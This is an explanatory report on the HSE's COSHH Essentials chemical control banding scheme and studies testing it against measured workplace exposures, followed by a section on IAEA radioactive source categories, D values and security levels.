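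The two changes for cubic metres of high-volatility liquid also correct the irregular predictions for EP4 liquids. With regular tenfold steps, the predicted exposure would be 50 to 500 ppm under engineering control and 5 to 50 ppm under containment. Group B would need containment and group C would need an expert, as in the chart and as for solids in the same band. In the derived table, engineering control is enough for group B even though the predicted range reaches 500 ppm, ten times the top of the target.

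The chart also combines high volatility and high dustiness in one column. As a result, it assigns engineering control to kilogram quantities of a fine group A powder too, although the derivation requires only general ventilation.

### Why group E goes to an expert

Group E has no target range, so the rule has nothing to compare the predicted exposure with. HSE explains that existing knowledge is not enough to identify with confidence a level of exposure without significant risk of genetic damage, the cancers it causes, or allergies of the airways. Users therefore need expert advice for any group E substance, whether they handle a gram or a tonne, and can skip the questions about amount and volatility.

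Control approach 4 refers the user to an expert, who may recommend whatever the case requires, rather than specifying a stronger kind of equipment. HSE gives it no reduction factor. A user may reach approach 4 because nobody can set a target, as in group E, or because containment is not predicted to meet the target, as with the group D liquid above.

Normally, a group E ingredient puts the whole mixture in group E. HSE considers this too cautious for mixtures that the user makes if the group E ingredient is a respiratory sensitiser, makes up at least 0.1% but less than 0.5% of the mixture, and the rest belongs in group A or B. For these mixtures, a separate table assigns control approaches 1 to 3 according to the amount and the dustiness or volatility of the main ingredient.

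### Tasks shorter than 15 minutes

The original scheme did not account for how long a task lasts. HSE added duration to the online version as a final adjustment. If a worker uses the chemical for less than 15 minutes a day in total, the hazard group stays the same, but containment drops to engineering control, and engineering control drops to general ventilation. This reduction does not apply to control approach 4.

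HSE's advisory committee judged that the controls required for prolonged use were not reasonably practicable to the same degree for a brief task. The technical guide supports this with a calculation. Dropping one control approach raises exposure about tenfold. Thirty minutes at ten times an eight-hour limit, with no other exposure that day, is equivalent to 300 minutes at the limit, which is less than the 480-minute shift. Fifteen minutes is equivalent to 150 minutes, under a third of the shift.

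This argument works for harm that builds up with the total dose over a day. It is weaker for chemicals that act within minutes, because averaging over a shift does not lower the peak. Under the rule, a worker who handles a few millilitres of the group D liquid for ten minutes gets local exhaust instead of containment, even though the liquid is labelled "Fatal if inhaled". The user also assesses each chemical separately, so someone who spends ten minutes on each of several chemicals could qualify for the reduction every time.

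### From a number to a piece of equipment

The user uses the control approach number to find the guidance sheet for the task, such as emptying drums or weighing powder. The first edition had sixty sheets, covering equipment design, maintenance, cleaning and training as well as ventilation. In the 1999 guide, a fictional lacquer company adds 50 to 100 litres of a solvent to a reactor in each batch. The solvent irritates the airways, which puts it in group C, and it has medium volatility, so the control approach is containment. The company follows the sheets for emptying drums and mixing, buys a suitable drum pump and trains its staff to use it.

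The solvent is also flammable. The method covers only harm to health, so the company has to assess the fire risk separately. Preventing fire or environmental damage can require stricter controls than the chart does. In this example, the enclosed pump also reduces the fire risk.

### Substances and tasks outside the method

COSHH Essentials cannot assess gases or liquids used above their boiling point. It also cannot assess dust and vapour together, because it predicts them separately and the controls differ. A user who tips powder into a solvent has to assess each separately as it goes into the mixing container. Once the powder is in the liquid, its dustiness no longer matters, and HSE treats a solid dissolved or dispersed in water as a liquid of low volatility. For the few solids that evaporate noticeably, such as iodine and naphthalene, the user works out the controls for both dust and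 vapour and uses the stricter one.

Spraying can put far more of a liquid into the air than its boiling point suggests. HSE has separate sheets for some spraying tasks and otherwise advises a stricter approach than the chart gives. The scheme does not cover pesticides, veterinary medicines, lead or asbestos. The 1999 edition also excluded dust and fumes created by the work, because they come with no label. HSE has since added advice for some of them, including wood dust, flour dust and certain soldering fumes.

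### Legal weight and present use

Firms do not have to use COSHH Essentials, but HSE says that those that follow it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. In an August 1999 circular, *COSHH essentials*, HSE told inspectors to recommend the package to firms that had trouble assessing chemical risks. If controls still proved inadequate, inspectors could take action, but they were to take the firm's effort into account.

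HSE's Michael Topping reported in *COSHH Essentials* (2002) that, of 500 early purchasers surveyed by telephone, 80% had used the package and only 5% found it fairly difficult. Three quarters had taken some action. In Zalk and Nelson's breakdown, 67% had checked that existing controls worked and 36% had changed a control. The survey relied on the buyers' own accounts and did not measure the air in their workplaces. A free web version followed on 30 April 2002.

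HSE has withdrawn the printed guide but still offers the online tool and the guidance sheets. It currently advises that completing the tool does not by itself satisfy the legal duty to assess risk. Employers must check that the sheets fully describe their task, and must take account of any air measurements or health checks they have.

The hazard statements the tool uses may soon change. In a ministerial answer of 10 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Chemicals*, 2026), the government said it planned to legislate in 2027 to align British classification rules with the EU's, after an industry survey on the costs and possibly another public consultation. The question was about the EU's new hazard classes, which include endocrine disruptors. HSE's 2017 list of hazard statements predates those classes. Unless HSE assigns the new human health statements to a group, an endocrine disruptor with no other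 health hazard on its label would fall into group A by default.

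## Testing control banding against measured workplace exposures

COSHH Essentials protects a worker only if four conditions hold. The target range for the chemical must be low enough to be safe. The predicted exposure must be close to or above the real exposure. The equipment must cut exposure by as much as HSE assumes, which is tenfold for engineering control and a hundredfold for containment. The user must enter the right hazard statements, amount, and dustiness or volatility. Most studies have tested only one or two of these conditions.

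The tool can recommend too little control (under-control), which leaves workers breathing more of a chemical than they should, or too much (over-control), which makes an employer pay for equipment that the task does not need. Some studies measure these errors by comparing air samples with the target range, while others compare the recommended control with the one an expert would choose, so their error rates are not always comparable.

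### Are the target ranges low enough?

When HSE designed the tool, Ivan Brooke compared the target ranges with British health-based exposure limits for 111 substances and found only two whose limit was below the range. In *An Assessment of the Robustness of the COSHH-Essentials*, Vaughan and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah (2017) repeated the comparison with limits for 850 substances from nine bodies in various countries. They also included a few of the no-effect levels that companies calculate when they register chemicals under REACH, and concluded that the ranges were still valid.

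Brooke's test was fairly lenient, because a limit anywhere inside the range passes, even though exposure at the top of the range would exceed it. Lee, Slaven and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of the COSHH Essentials Model with a Mixture of Organic Chemicals*, compare two solvents, toluene and styrene. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists set an advisory limit of 20 ppm for both. Toluene carried a warning about possible harm to an unborn child, which put it in group D, with a target below 0.5 ppm. Styrene was then classified only as harmful by inhalation, which put it in group B, with a target of 5 to 50 ppm. The tool was therefore at least forty times stricter than the limit for toluene, but allowed styrene exposures up to two and a half times the limit.

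Exposure limits may also be a poor standard of safety. Roach and Rappaport (1990), cited in *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials* (Jones and Nicas, 2006), found that American limits from 1976 matched the exposures measured in industry better than the exposures that caused no harm. A tool that agrees with such limits may only reproduce current practice. Jones and Nicas instead calculated margins of safety by dividing the lowest dose in animal tests that could place a chemical in a hazard group by the highest concentration in the group's target range.

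For long-term harm, the European criteria of the time placed a vapour in group C if it injured rats at 0.025 milligrams per litre or more, breathed for six hours a day. Averaged over an eight-hour shift, that is about 19 milligrams per cubic metre. The top of the group's target range is 5 ppm, or about 20 milligrams per cubic metre for a vapour with a molecular weight of 100. The margin, which is the first figure divided by the second, is slightly below 1, so a worker at the top of the range could breathe more than the dose that injured the rats. For an equally toxic dust, the top of the range is 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre and the margin is about 190.

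These are worst cases, because most chemicals in a group are less toxic than its criteria allow. The GHS criteria behind today's hazard statements are also more cautious. They start the corresponding category at 0.2 milligrams per litre for vapours, which raises the worst-case margin in this example to about 7. Margins of this size are typical of British workplace limits but small for environmental protection. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's method, the suggested safe level for the public from a similar animal study would be the harmful dose divided by 10,000.

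Control banding also assumes that hazard statements put chemicals in the right order. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* (2025) sorts chemicals into fifths by estimated safe dose and compares the result with the hazard statements of 2,719 substances. The most potent fifth contained 54% of the substances labelled "Fatal if inhaled", 39% of those labelled "Toxic if inhaled" and 29% of those labelled "Harmful if inhaled". The order is right, but the potencies overlap so much that the label alone will place some chemicals in too lenient a group and others in too strict a group.

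### Predicted and measured exposures

In 2003, researchers at the German institute BAuA compared the tool's predictions with their own field measurements and with industry data. Jones and Nicas (2006) report in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations* that most of the measurements fell within or below the predicted ranges. The main exceptions were varnishes, solvents and adhesives used in small quantities under general ventilation, for which 5% to 22% of air samples exceeded the predicted ranges. For powders handled with local exhaust, in work with dyestuffs and in making grinding wheels, 5% to 7% of samples did so. Workers had spread the small amounts of solvent over large surfaces, from which liquids evaporate quickly. The tool accounts for the amount of liquid used but not the area it covers.

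Lee and colleagues tested the predictions at an American paint factory with 265 employees. They took 24 full-shift samples from workers who mixed batches of paint, and measured five solvents in each:

| Solvent | Boiling point (°C) | Litres used per shift | Typical exposure (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone | 56 | 391 | 35.1 |
| Methyl ethyl ketone | 79 | 471 | 4.9 |
| Toluene | 111 | 15 | 1.6 |
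| Ethylbenzene | 136 | 870 | 0.8 |
| Xylenes | 138 | 859 | 0.6 |

All five solvents have medium volatility and fall in the same amount band, so the tool predicts the same exposure for each: 50 to 500 ppm under general ventilation and 0.5 to 5 ppm with containment. But workers breathed almost sixty times as much acetone as xylenes, even though the factory used less than half as much acetone. The volatility band is too wide to distinguish a liquid that boils at 56 °C from one that boils at 138 °C.

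The factory mixed the paint in closed vessels, but workers added some ingredients by hand and filled the containers in the open, so neither prediction fits the task exactly. The prediction for general ventilation is far too high for every solvent except acetone. The prediction for containment is about right for the three least volatile solvents and much too low for acetone.

*Evaluation of the exposure prediction component* (Kimbrough, Oestenstad and Beasley, 2020) used a larger sample of 757 measurements, covering 94 groups of workers with similar exposures, from workplaces that NIOSH had investigated. Most of the measurements were of vapours at low concentrations, which the tool vastly overestimated. The overestimate grew as the amount, volatility and other inputs increased. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this partly to the tenfold steps between the tool's predicted ranges. Their findings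 apply only to low vapour exposures and do not show whether the tool is cautious enough for dusts or heavy exposures.

*Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management* (Shin and Byeon, 2021) compared the predictions with official monitoring data from 1,164 workplaces in South Korea. For solids, typical measured exposure was about 40% higher in band EP4 than in band EP2, whereas the predicted exposure is a hundred times higher. For liquids, measured exposure in EP4 was about a tenth of that in EP3. The data did not record which controls each workplace had, so Shin and Byeon assumed general ventilation everywhere. A factory that handles tonnes of fine powder may well have enclosed the process already, which would reduce the measured differences even if the predictions for uncontrolled work were correct.

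### Degreasing tanks and bag filling

Jones and Nicas tested whether control equipment kept exposures within the target ranges. They used NIOSH reports from 1981 to 2002 on 34 facilities with vapour degreasers (tanks of heated solvent for cleaning metal parts) and 22 facilities where workers filled bags with powders or granules. They recorded an under-control error when a sample exceeded the top of the target range even though control equipment was present. The error rate was 78% for degreasing (139 of 179 samples) and 48% for bag filling (76 of 159).

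These rates do not show how often the recommended equipment failed, because many workplaces had weaker equipment than the tool would have recommended. A breakdown by recommendation is more informative. Slot exhaust, in the second column, is a form of local exhaust ventilation:

| Task and recommended control | Equipment present | Samples above the target range |
|---|---|---|
| Degreasing, engineering control | Slot exhaust | 30 of 38 (79%) |
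| Degreasing, expert advice | Slot exhaust | 105 of 117 (90%) |
| Degreasing, expert advice | Containment | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Bag filling, engineering control | Slot exhaust | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Bag filling, containment or expert advice | Slot exhaust | 75 of 91 (82%) |

All but one of the 76 errors in bag filling came from workplaces that had slot exhaust where the tool called for containment or an expert. Slot exhaust was not enough for toxic dusts in those samples, as the tool would have predicted. For degreasing, Jones and Nicas's paper on safety margins gives an error rate of 55% (34 of 62 samples), excluding tanks that had slot exhaust where the tool called for an expert.

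The first row is the strongest evidence against the tool, since exposures at these tanks exceeded the target in 79% of samples even with the recommended type of equipment. But the equipment may have been in poor condition, because only two of the 13 degreasing facilities known to have local exhaust had a record of adequate airflow at the tank. HSE's tenfold reduction may be realistic for well-maintained exhaust systems but too optimistic for those in many workshops. Ogden (2010) raises the same doubt about data sheets that specify controls, because the effectiveness of most controls depends on how people install, maintain and use them.

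The NIOSH investigators did not choose sampling days at random, and they took some samples in the work area rather than in workers' breathing zones. Counting only breathing-zone samples hardly changes the overall error rates, but the choice of exposure standard changes them much more. Only 9% of the samples taken with controls in place exceeded American exposure limits, although most of the legal limits for the degreasing solvents were about forty years old.

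In their revised tool, Shin and Byeon assume that local exhaust cuts exposure threefold and containment tenfold, much smaller reductions than HSE assumes. They base this on an exposure model by Cherrie and Schneider, who credit only well-designed and well-maintained local controls with a tenfold cut. Under these assumptions, the workshop described earlier, which uses five litres of a group B liquid of medium volatility, would need containment instead of local exhaust. A threefold cut would reduce its exposure range of 50 to 500 ppm to about 17 to 167 ppm, and the top of that range is well above the 50 ppm target.

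### Whether users enter the right information

*Training Health and Safety Committees to Use Control Banding* (Bracker, Morse and Simcox, 2009) describes a half-day workshop that taught COSHH Essentials to 68 people from 34 American workplaces. Ten of the workplaces went on to use the tool. One of the instructors, a certified industrial hygienist (a specialist in workplace exposures), then checked 21 of their assessments. She agreed with the hazard group in 90% of cases, the amount in 86%, the dustiness or volatility in 90% and the resulting control approach in 81%. Users had found exactly the right set of risk phrases, the European forerunners of hazard statements, in only 67% of cases, but many of these mistakes did not change the result because several phrases lead to the same hazard group.

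This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The participants were trained and could phone an instructor for help with risk phrases, and many had health and safety professionals on their teams. None was known to come from a workplace with fewer than 20 employees, although HSE designed the tool for small firms.

The ETEAM project, which BAuA sponsored, found much less consistency. Its researchers asked users to estimate exposures from identical workplace descriptions, then compared the results. The users worked with several simple screening tools, including BAuA's own EMKG-EXPO-TOOL, which is related to a German control banding scheme. In *Validity of Tier 1 Modelling Tools and Impacts on Exposure Assessments*, Schlueter and Tischer (2020) report that estimates for the same situation and tool generally differed by several orders of magnitude. They consider this variation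 likely to outweigh any caution built into the tools. The users found the tools easy to learn, and fuller workplace descriptions made their answers less consistent.

Vague inputs caused the most trouble, especially activity type and powder dustiness. Users of COSHH Essentials also rate dustiness, but they choose from only three options, which may partly explain why Bracker's participants agreed so often with the instructor. Because the bands are so broad, however, a single wrong choice can change the predicted exposure tenfold.

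Some users cannot find the risk phrases they need. Jones and Nicas searched an official database and found entries for 6 of the 7 degreasing solvents but only 4 of the 19 bagged substances. Freon, a solvent that can disturb the heart's rhythm, had no clearly matching phrase, so it went into group A by default. Bracker and colleagues recommend putting chemicals without risk phrases or toxicity data in group C instead.

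### Comparing the final recommendation with expert judgement

Errors at different steps can cancel out, so some researchers have judged COSHH Essentials by its final recommendation. Hashimoto and colleagues (2007) applied the tool at 12 workplaces of a Japanese petroleum company, where experts had already measured exposures and the company had installed controls accordingly. The tool recommended more control than necessary in seven cases and too little in none. It also referred the user to an expert in eight cases. Lee and colleagues cite the study as a favourable result, although the sample was small and a large company with its own experts needs the tool less than a small workshop does.

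Bracker and colleagues compared the tool's advice with the opinions of the hygienist and of the workplaces' own teams. They left out 10 of the 30 tasks because the tool had recommended expert advice for them. All three agreed on 13 of the remaining 20 (65%). In the other seven, the tool was probably too strict in five and too lenient in two. In one of the lenient cases, the tool predicted little exposure to a metal-machining coolant because the liquid evaporates slowly, but machining turns it into a mist. Nobody measured the air, so these results show only how well the tool matches professional opinion.

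*How Safe is Control Banding?* (Tischer, Bredendiek-Kämper and colleagues, 2009) evaluated the German scheme EMKG by comparing exposure limits with workplace measurements and computer simulations. According to Lee and colleagues, the results showed that the scheme could not guarantee compliance with the limits.

### Why a cautious average can mislead

A tool can overestimate exposure on average and still fail to protect the workers who handle the most toxic chemicals. In Jones and Nicas's samples from degreasing tanks without exhaust ventilation, 98 of 117 samples (84%) met the target for chemicals that the tool assigned to engineering control, so those controls would have been unnecessary. For chemicals that it assigned to an expert, only 4 of 50 (8%) met the target. Pooling the two sets gives an over-control rate of 61%, which makes the tool look too strict.

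One reason is that the target falls tenfold with each step from group A to group D, while a leaking tank releases the same amount of vapour however toxic the vapour is. At the paint factory, typical exposure to toluene was 1.6 ppm. This was below the group B target but more than three times the upper limit of the group D target, which applied to toluene.

The choice of sample can also make a tool look safer than it is. Schlueter and Tischer describe a Korean test of three other exposure models on 51 cleaning tasks, in which all three tended to overestimate low exposures and underestimate high ones. If COSHH Essentials has the same tendency, a sample of mostly low exposures, like that of Kimbrough and colleagues, would show a large average overestimate even if the tool underestimated the few highest exposures.

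Referrals to experts raise a similar problem, because researchers can rarely fault them as too lenient. Shin and Byeon's sample contained only strictly regulated substances, all in the highest hazard group, so the tool recommended expert advice at all 1,164 workplaces. At 915 of them, average exposure was at most a twentieth of the legal limit. At 11, the average was above half the limit or the highest reading was above the limit. The recommendation was cautious, but because every workplace received it, an inspector could not use it to find those 11.

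Shin and Byeon also tried choosing the hazard group from the exposure limit instead of the hazard statements. This produced a wider spread of results, but it rated 46 of the 456 workplaces with liquids, and only one of the 708 with solids, as less risky than their measurements showed.

### The comparison with no assessment

Several defenders of COSHH Essentials, including Andrew Garrod of HSE, reply that it is an integrated tool and that researchers should not judge it by its exposure predictions alone. Lee and colleagues accept that it is integrated but still see value in testing its parts. If the predictions are wrong, the tool's advice can be good only when other errors happen to offset them.

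A stronger defence is that critics compare the tool with a professional assessment that most small firms would never commission. Without the tool, many would do no assessment at all. In a survey of 1,000 British workplaces that used chemicals regularly or heavily, only half of the employers' representatives understood the term "occupational exposure limit". Bracker and colleagues argue that control banding helps workplaces with little access to hygienists take a first step. For eight tasks in their study, the tool recommended more control than was in place, and every workplace involved said it had used or would use the result to justify improvements.

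This defence is convincing where the tool prompts an employer to fit an exhaust hood they would otherwise have gone without, but weaker where it gives false reassurance. COSHH Essentials did not show users the target concentrations, so an employer who installed the recommended equipment had no figure to compare with air measurements. Jones and Nicas wanted HSE to give users these figures, along with advice on testing whether equipment works. The International Occupational Hygiene Association (IOHA, 2010) supported control banding but also called for research to verify that workplaces achieve the required degree of control.

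### Newer tools and the evidence since 2020

Developers have revised several related tools in response to the ETEAM results. BAuA released a new version of the EMKG-EXPO-TOOL in 2018, with better guidance for users, and then began work on a replacement with recalibrated models, especially for dusty substances. Lee, Lamb and colleagues tested the EMKG-EXPO-TOOL and three other simple tools on 53 exposure situations in *Evaluation of Exposure Assessment Tools under REACH* (2019). The EMKG-EXPO-TOOL was more cautious than both versions of ECETOC TRA, its most widely used rival, though this finding covers only fairly volatile liquids and a few types of task. In the larger ETEAM comparison, simple tools usually overestimated exposure but were not cautious enough for some activities.

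Tools that require more information seem to underestimate exposure less often. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden compared typical measured exposures with the high-end estimates of three models. The measurements exceeded the estimate in 31% of cases for ECETOC TRA, 17% for the Dutch tool Stoffenmanager and 3% for ART, the most detailed. But extra questions give users more chances to answer wrongly, and an employer without training may find a detailed model too hard to use.

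Some recent methods do not use predicted exposure to choose equipment. The French method in *A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings* (2023) sorts chemical products into three priority bands, and the employer then draws up a plan to reduce the risks. According to AIHA's *Banding Strategies for Protecting Workers*, occupational exposure banding gives users a target range, but they must measure exposures to check whether the workplace is within it. Showing the target addresses Jones and Nicas's complaint about hidden targets, but measuring exposures brings back the cost of air sampling that control banding was meant to spare small firms.

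NIOSH tested six control banding methods on six engineered nanomaterials, a class of materials for which few regulators have set exposure limits. *25 years of research and regulation* (2025) reports that the methods appeared cautious and protective, but NIOSH wanted more exposure and toxicity data to validate them.

There is now broad evidence that the target ranges match existing exposure limits, but much less on how well controls perform in small firms. In 2006, Jones and Nicas proposed an experiment in which small business owners and a trained hygienist would independently apply COSHH Essentials to the same tasks, and researchers would take air measurements before and after any changes to the controls. None of the later studies described above carried out this experiment.

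## Radioactive source categories and security levels

A radioactive source can injure anyone who picks it up, including a thief who does not know what it is. To grade this danger, the IAEA starts with a figure called the D value.

### What a D value measures

Every radionuclide (a radioactive form of an element, such as caesium-137) has its own D value, the activity above which an uncontrolled source could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that lowers their quality of life. Activity is the number of atoms that decay each second, and one terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays per second.

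According to the IAEA's 2005 safety guide *Categorization of Radioactive Sources*, the D value is the lower of two calculated activities, D1 and D2. D1 is calculated for an unshielded but intact source that someone carries in the hand for an hour, carries in a pocket for ten hours, or shares a room with for days to weeks. D2 is calculated for material that a fire, an explosion or a person disperses and that people inhale, swallow or get on their skin.

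For each scenario, the IAEA calculates the activity that would deliver a harmful dose. It measures doses in gray (Gy), a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The reference doses include 1 Gy to the bone marrow in two days, 5 Gy to the thyroid in two days, and 25 Gy to tissue 2 centimetres from a source in a pocket or 1 centimetre from a source in the hand. According to the IAEA's *Categorization of radioactive sources* (2003), one of the lung criteria, 25 Gy in a year from inhaled material, is the dose that killed beagles within 18 months. The IAEA does not count reddened skin or temporary changes in the blood as dangerous.

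The D value is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60, 0.1 TBq for caesium-137, 1 TBq for strontium-90 and 2,000 TBq for tritium. On this scale, 0.1 TBq of caesium-137 is as dangerous as 2,000 TBq of tritium.

A D value can mislead when the scenario behind it does not apply. The IAEA gives the example of an unused reactor fuel assembly, which contains about 30 times the D value of uranium-235. That D value is based on the amount of uranium that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The fuel's composition and geometry make a chain reaction impossible, so the ratio is effectively zero.

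### From A/D ratio to category

Dividing a source's activity, A, by its D value gives the A/D ratio, which determines its category:

| Category | A/D ratio | Typical sources | Effect of staying close to the unshielded source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Blood irradiators, large radiotherapy sources | Probably fatal within minutes to an hour |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Industrial radiography sources | Possibly fatal within hours to days |
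| 3 | 1 to under 10 | High-activity industrial gauges, gauges for surveying boreholes | Possibly but not likely fatal within days to weeks |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Bone densitometers, static eliminators | Permanent injury very unlikely |
| 5 | Below 0.01 but above the exempt quantity | X-ray fluorescence devices | No permanent injury |

The boundary at 1 follows from the definition of D. The IAEA set the next boundary at 10 because a source ten times the D value could give a life-threatening exposure in a relatively short time. It based the boundaries at 1,000 and 0.01 on operating experience, professional judgement and lessons from accidents. The boundary at 1,000 separates the most powerful sources from those used in high-dose-rate brachytherapy, in which doctors briefly place a source in or beside a tumour. The IAEA advises against subdividing the categories because finer steps would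 imply more precision than the method has.

Hospitals use caesium-137 to irradiate blood for transplant patients. The D value for caesium-137 is 0.1 TBq, so an irradiator with an activity of 260 TBq has an A/D ratio of 2,600, which puts it in Category 1.

A cobalt-60 source of 56 TBq has a ratio of 1,867 and also starts in Category 1. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity every 5.27 years, so the source reaches the Category 2 boundary of 30 TBq after a little under five years. After three half-lives, or roughly 15 years, 7 TBq remain and the ratio is 233. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so the blood irradiator would stay above the boundary for about 42 years.

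The national regulator decides whether the cobalt source moves to Category 2 or keeps its original category, and the IAEA asks regulators to state their choice in the regulations. Reclassifying a decayed source is consistent with grading by hazard alone, because the source has become less dangerous. Keeping the original category is simpler and more cautious, but the hospital may pay for more protection than the remaining cobalt needs. Regulators also add up the ratios of sources that a thief could reach by breaching a single barrier.

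### Security levels A, B and C

The IAEA's 2019 security guide has three security levels for radioactive sources, which call for high (A), intermediate (B) and baseline (C) protection against theft. The guide gives these words more content by setting goals for each part of a security system:

| Function | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Detect any attempted theft immediately, including by an insider | Detect any attempted theft | Detect a theft |
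| Delay | Hold a thief up long enough for high protection | Long enough for intermediate protection | Long enough for baseline protection |
| Response | Respond immediately, with enough resources to prevent the theft | Immediately begin a response to interrupt the theft | Alert responders promptly and take appropriate action after a theft |

At all three levels, the holder must immediately detect unauthorized access to the source's location. The levels also share the same security management goals, which require the holder to check that staff are trustworthy, control access, protect sensitive information, train people, keep an inventory and have a security plan. Where levels share a goal, the IAEA expects the holder to meet it more rigorously at the higher level.

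Detection, delay and response depend on one another. Suppose staff need two minutes to check an alarm and the police then need ten minutes to arrive. The barriers between the alarm sensor and the source must delay a thief for more than twelve minutes. A strong door outside the first sensor adds nothing to this time, because the thief can cut through it before any alarm sounds.

By default, Category 1 sources get security level A, Category 2 level B and Category 3 level C. For Categories 4 and 5, the IAEA considers the general safety requirements for radioactive sources sufficient. Unlike COSHH Essentials, which requires the user to estimate exposure before a control can be selected, this scheme sets the default from the category alone. The circumstances of a particular source affect its security level only when a regulator adjusts the default, and without such adjustments the levels would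 just restate the categories.

The guide lists many reasons to raise a source's security level. Radiography devices are small, travel in vehicles and often work at remote sites, so they are easier to steal than an irradiator in a hospital basement. A source that is easy to handle may also attract thieves, because its built-in shielding protects them from a high dose. The regulator may also raise the level if a source is in a crowded city or far from the nearest response force, or if the official threat assessment worsens.

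Other circumstances justify less protection. Some medical radionuclides decay so fast that a thief would have little time to use them, and the guide suggests that regulators could set a cut-off such as ten days. Depleted uranium with an activity of 37 gigabecquerels (0.037 TBq) weighs about two tonnes, too much to be practical for an attack. Waste set in concrete is hard to move, recover or disperse. Moving a contaminated turbine rotor requires a crane, and the facility's operator would probably notice someone taking it.

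A regulator can adjust the security level for a whole type of device in its rules, for example by assigning certain borehole gauges to level B. It can also let holders propose a change for their own sources, subject to its approval. The levels concern theft, so a regulator that learns of a specific sabotage threat should require further measures.

### How practice and accidents affect the category

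The A/D ratio depends only on the radionuclide and its activity, but the IAEA uses it just for an initial ranking. It then considers the source's physical and chemical form, its shielding, how people use it and its accident record. The IAEA calls this step "necessarily subjective". The 2003 and 2005 guides give several examples of sources that ended up in a different category from the one their ratio indicated:

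| Source | A/D ratio | Category from ratio | Assigned category | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical strontium-90 generator | 740 | 2 | 1 | Likely to be in a remote, unsupervised place |
| Typical ytterbium-169 radiography source | 0.62 | 4 | 2 | Many accidental exposures in industrial radiography |
| Largest cobalt-60 level gauges | 12 | 2 | 3 | Access is generally low, and most level gauges are weaker |

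The generators, which turn heat from radioactive decay into electricity, are just as capable of injuring someone in a guarded building as on a remote coast. Their location affects how likely someone is to take or find them, so it is part of the risk, not the hazard.

The ytterbium source shows what can happen when the default rule is applied to a category that already includes such judgements. Based on its typical activity alone, it would not need any of the three security levels. But because other radiography sources have been involved in many accidents, it is in Category 2, so the default rule gives it level B protection against theft. Better training or equipment might do more than theft protection to prevent those accidents.

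The strongest level gauges, which measure how full a tank is, are in a lower category partly because access to them is limited. The lower category requires less protection. If a factory made its gauge easier to reach, the justification for the lower category would weaken, but the category would stay the same.

Regulators may also count the same fact twice. The IAEA considered the mobility of sources when it assigned categories, and its security guide lists portability as a reason to raise the security level. A regulator that uses both the categories and the security guide needs to know which facts the categories already reflect.

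Assigning categories by type of use has practical advantages. The IAEA wanted to avoid splitting one practice between two categories where it could, and a hospital can look up "blood irradiator" more easily than it can calculate a ratio. The IAEA puts all caesium blood irradiators in Category 1, although the smallest have a ratio of only 370.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the ratio alone to categorize sources, according to the National Academies' expert committee report *Radioactive Sources* (2021). A typical iridium-192 source for high-dose-rate brachytherapy has a ratio of 2.8, which puts it in Category 3 in the United States but Category 2 under the IAEA's system. The US scale separates hazard from circumstances more cleanly, but US rules have no built-in upward adjustment for this source, and the main security rule covers only Categories 1 and 2.

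### Contamination and clean-up costs

A thief could use conventional explosives to spread radioactive material over a city, often called a dirty bomb attack. The National Academies committee considered immediate deaths and severe radiation injuries from such a device unlikely, but thought that clean-up and loss of access to buildings could cost billions of dollars. The IAEA similarly states that if someone dispersed a Category 1 source, there would be little or no risk of immediate health effects more than a few hundred metres away, but the area needing clean-up could be a square kilometre or more.

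D values account only for severe early injuries, not for other consequences such as cancers that develop years later. The IAEA excluded social and economic consequences because no method existed for measuring and comparing them internationally, and clean-up costs because they vary between countries. It argued that early injuries would overshadow any added cancer risk in the short term, and that sources in higher categories would generally pose a higher cancer risk anyway.

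The National Academies committee rejected the argument about cancer as incomplete. Ranking sources by early injuries accounts for cancer only among the few people close enough to suffer those injuries. Many more people farther away could receive lower doses that still raise their risk of cancer.

The committee also pointed out that the US government has since modelled the economic damage from dirty bombs, with estimates in the billions of dollars for Category 3 as well as Category 1 sources. The Fukushima nuclear accident had already shown that doses far too low to cause early injuries can have serious, long-lasting social and economic effects. The National Academies concluded that a system based solely on early injuries may not protect society adequately. They recommended that the IAEA and the NRC consider including later cancers and socioeconomic effects in their categories, and then revise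 their security rules accordingly.

The categories do not account for the physical and chemical form of the radioactive material, and caesium chloride is the clearest example. By D value, a terabecquerel of cobalt-60 is more than three times as dangerous as one of caesium-137. Yet the cobalt in most sources is a solid metal that does not dissolve or disperse, while the caesium chloride in blood irradiators is a compressed powder that dissolves in water and disperses fairly easily. The caesium in borehole gauges has the same D value, although it is in a ceramic or glass that is much harder to spread. The committee supported eliminating caesium chloride from commercial applications. Hospitals can irradiate blood with X-ray machines instead, which the committee reported are considered equivalent.

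The IAEA's objection to using clean-up costs still has some merit, because governments notify one another before exporting Category 1 and 2 sources, and this would be harder if a source's category depended on local property prices. Contaminated areas are easier to compare than costs, and the IAEA already gives rough areas in its descriptions of the categories, although these areas depend on the weather and the clean-up standard. A regulator could also leave the category unchanged and raise the security level for easily dispersed material. This would keep the international hazard scale stable, but countries might then protect identical sources differently.

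The IAEA has not adopted the committee's proposal in the guides described here. Its 2019 revision of the security guide extended the advice from radioactive sources to other radioactive material but kept the D values. The revised guide allows a state to categorize material for security in another way, for example by considering different routes of exposure. In June 2020, IAEA representatives told the committee that the agency had no plan to re-evaluate its categories.

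### Binding rules in the United States

The NRC made the IAEA's categories legally binding through its security rule, 10 CFR Part 37, which dates from March 2013, according to the NRC's *Summary of Background Information that Informed the Category 3 Re-Evaluation*. The rule applies to Category 1 and 2 quantities of 16 listed radioactive materials. The NRC and 40 states that regulate under agreements with it oversee about 80,000 such quantities.

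Licence holders must investigate the background of anyone who has unescorted access, including by taking fingerprints and checking FBI records. They must be able to monitor, detect, assess and respond to unauthorized access. They must detect any attempted theft of Category 1 material immediately, whereas for Category 2 material they must verify every week that it is still there. This difference resembles the one between the IAEA's security levels A and B, although the American rule attaches its duties directly to the categories.

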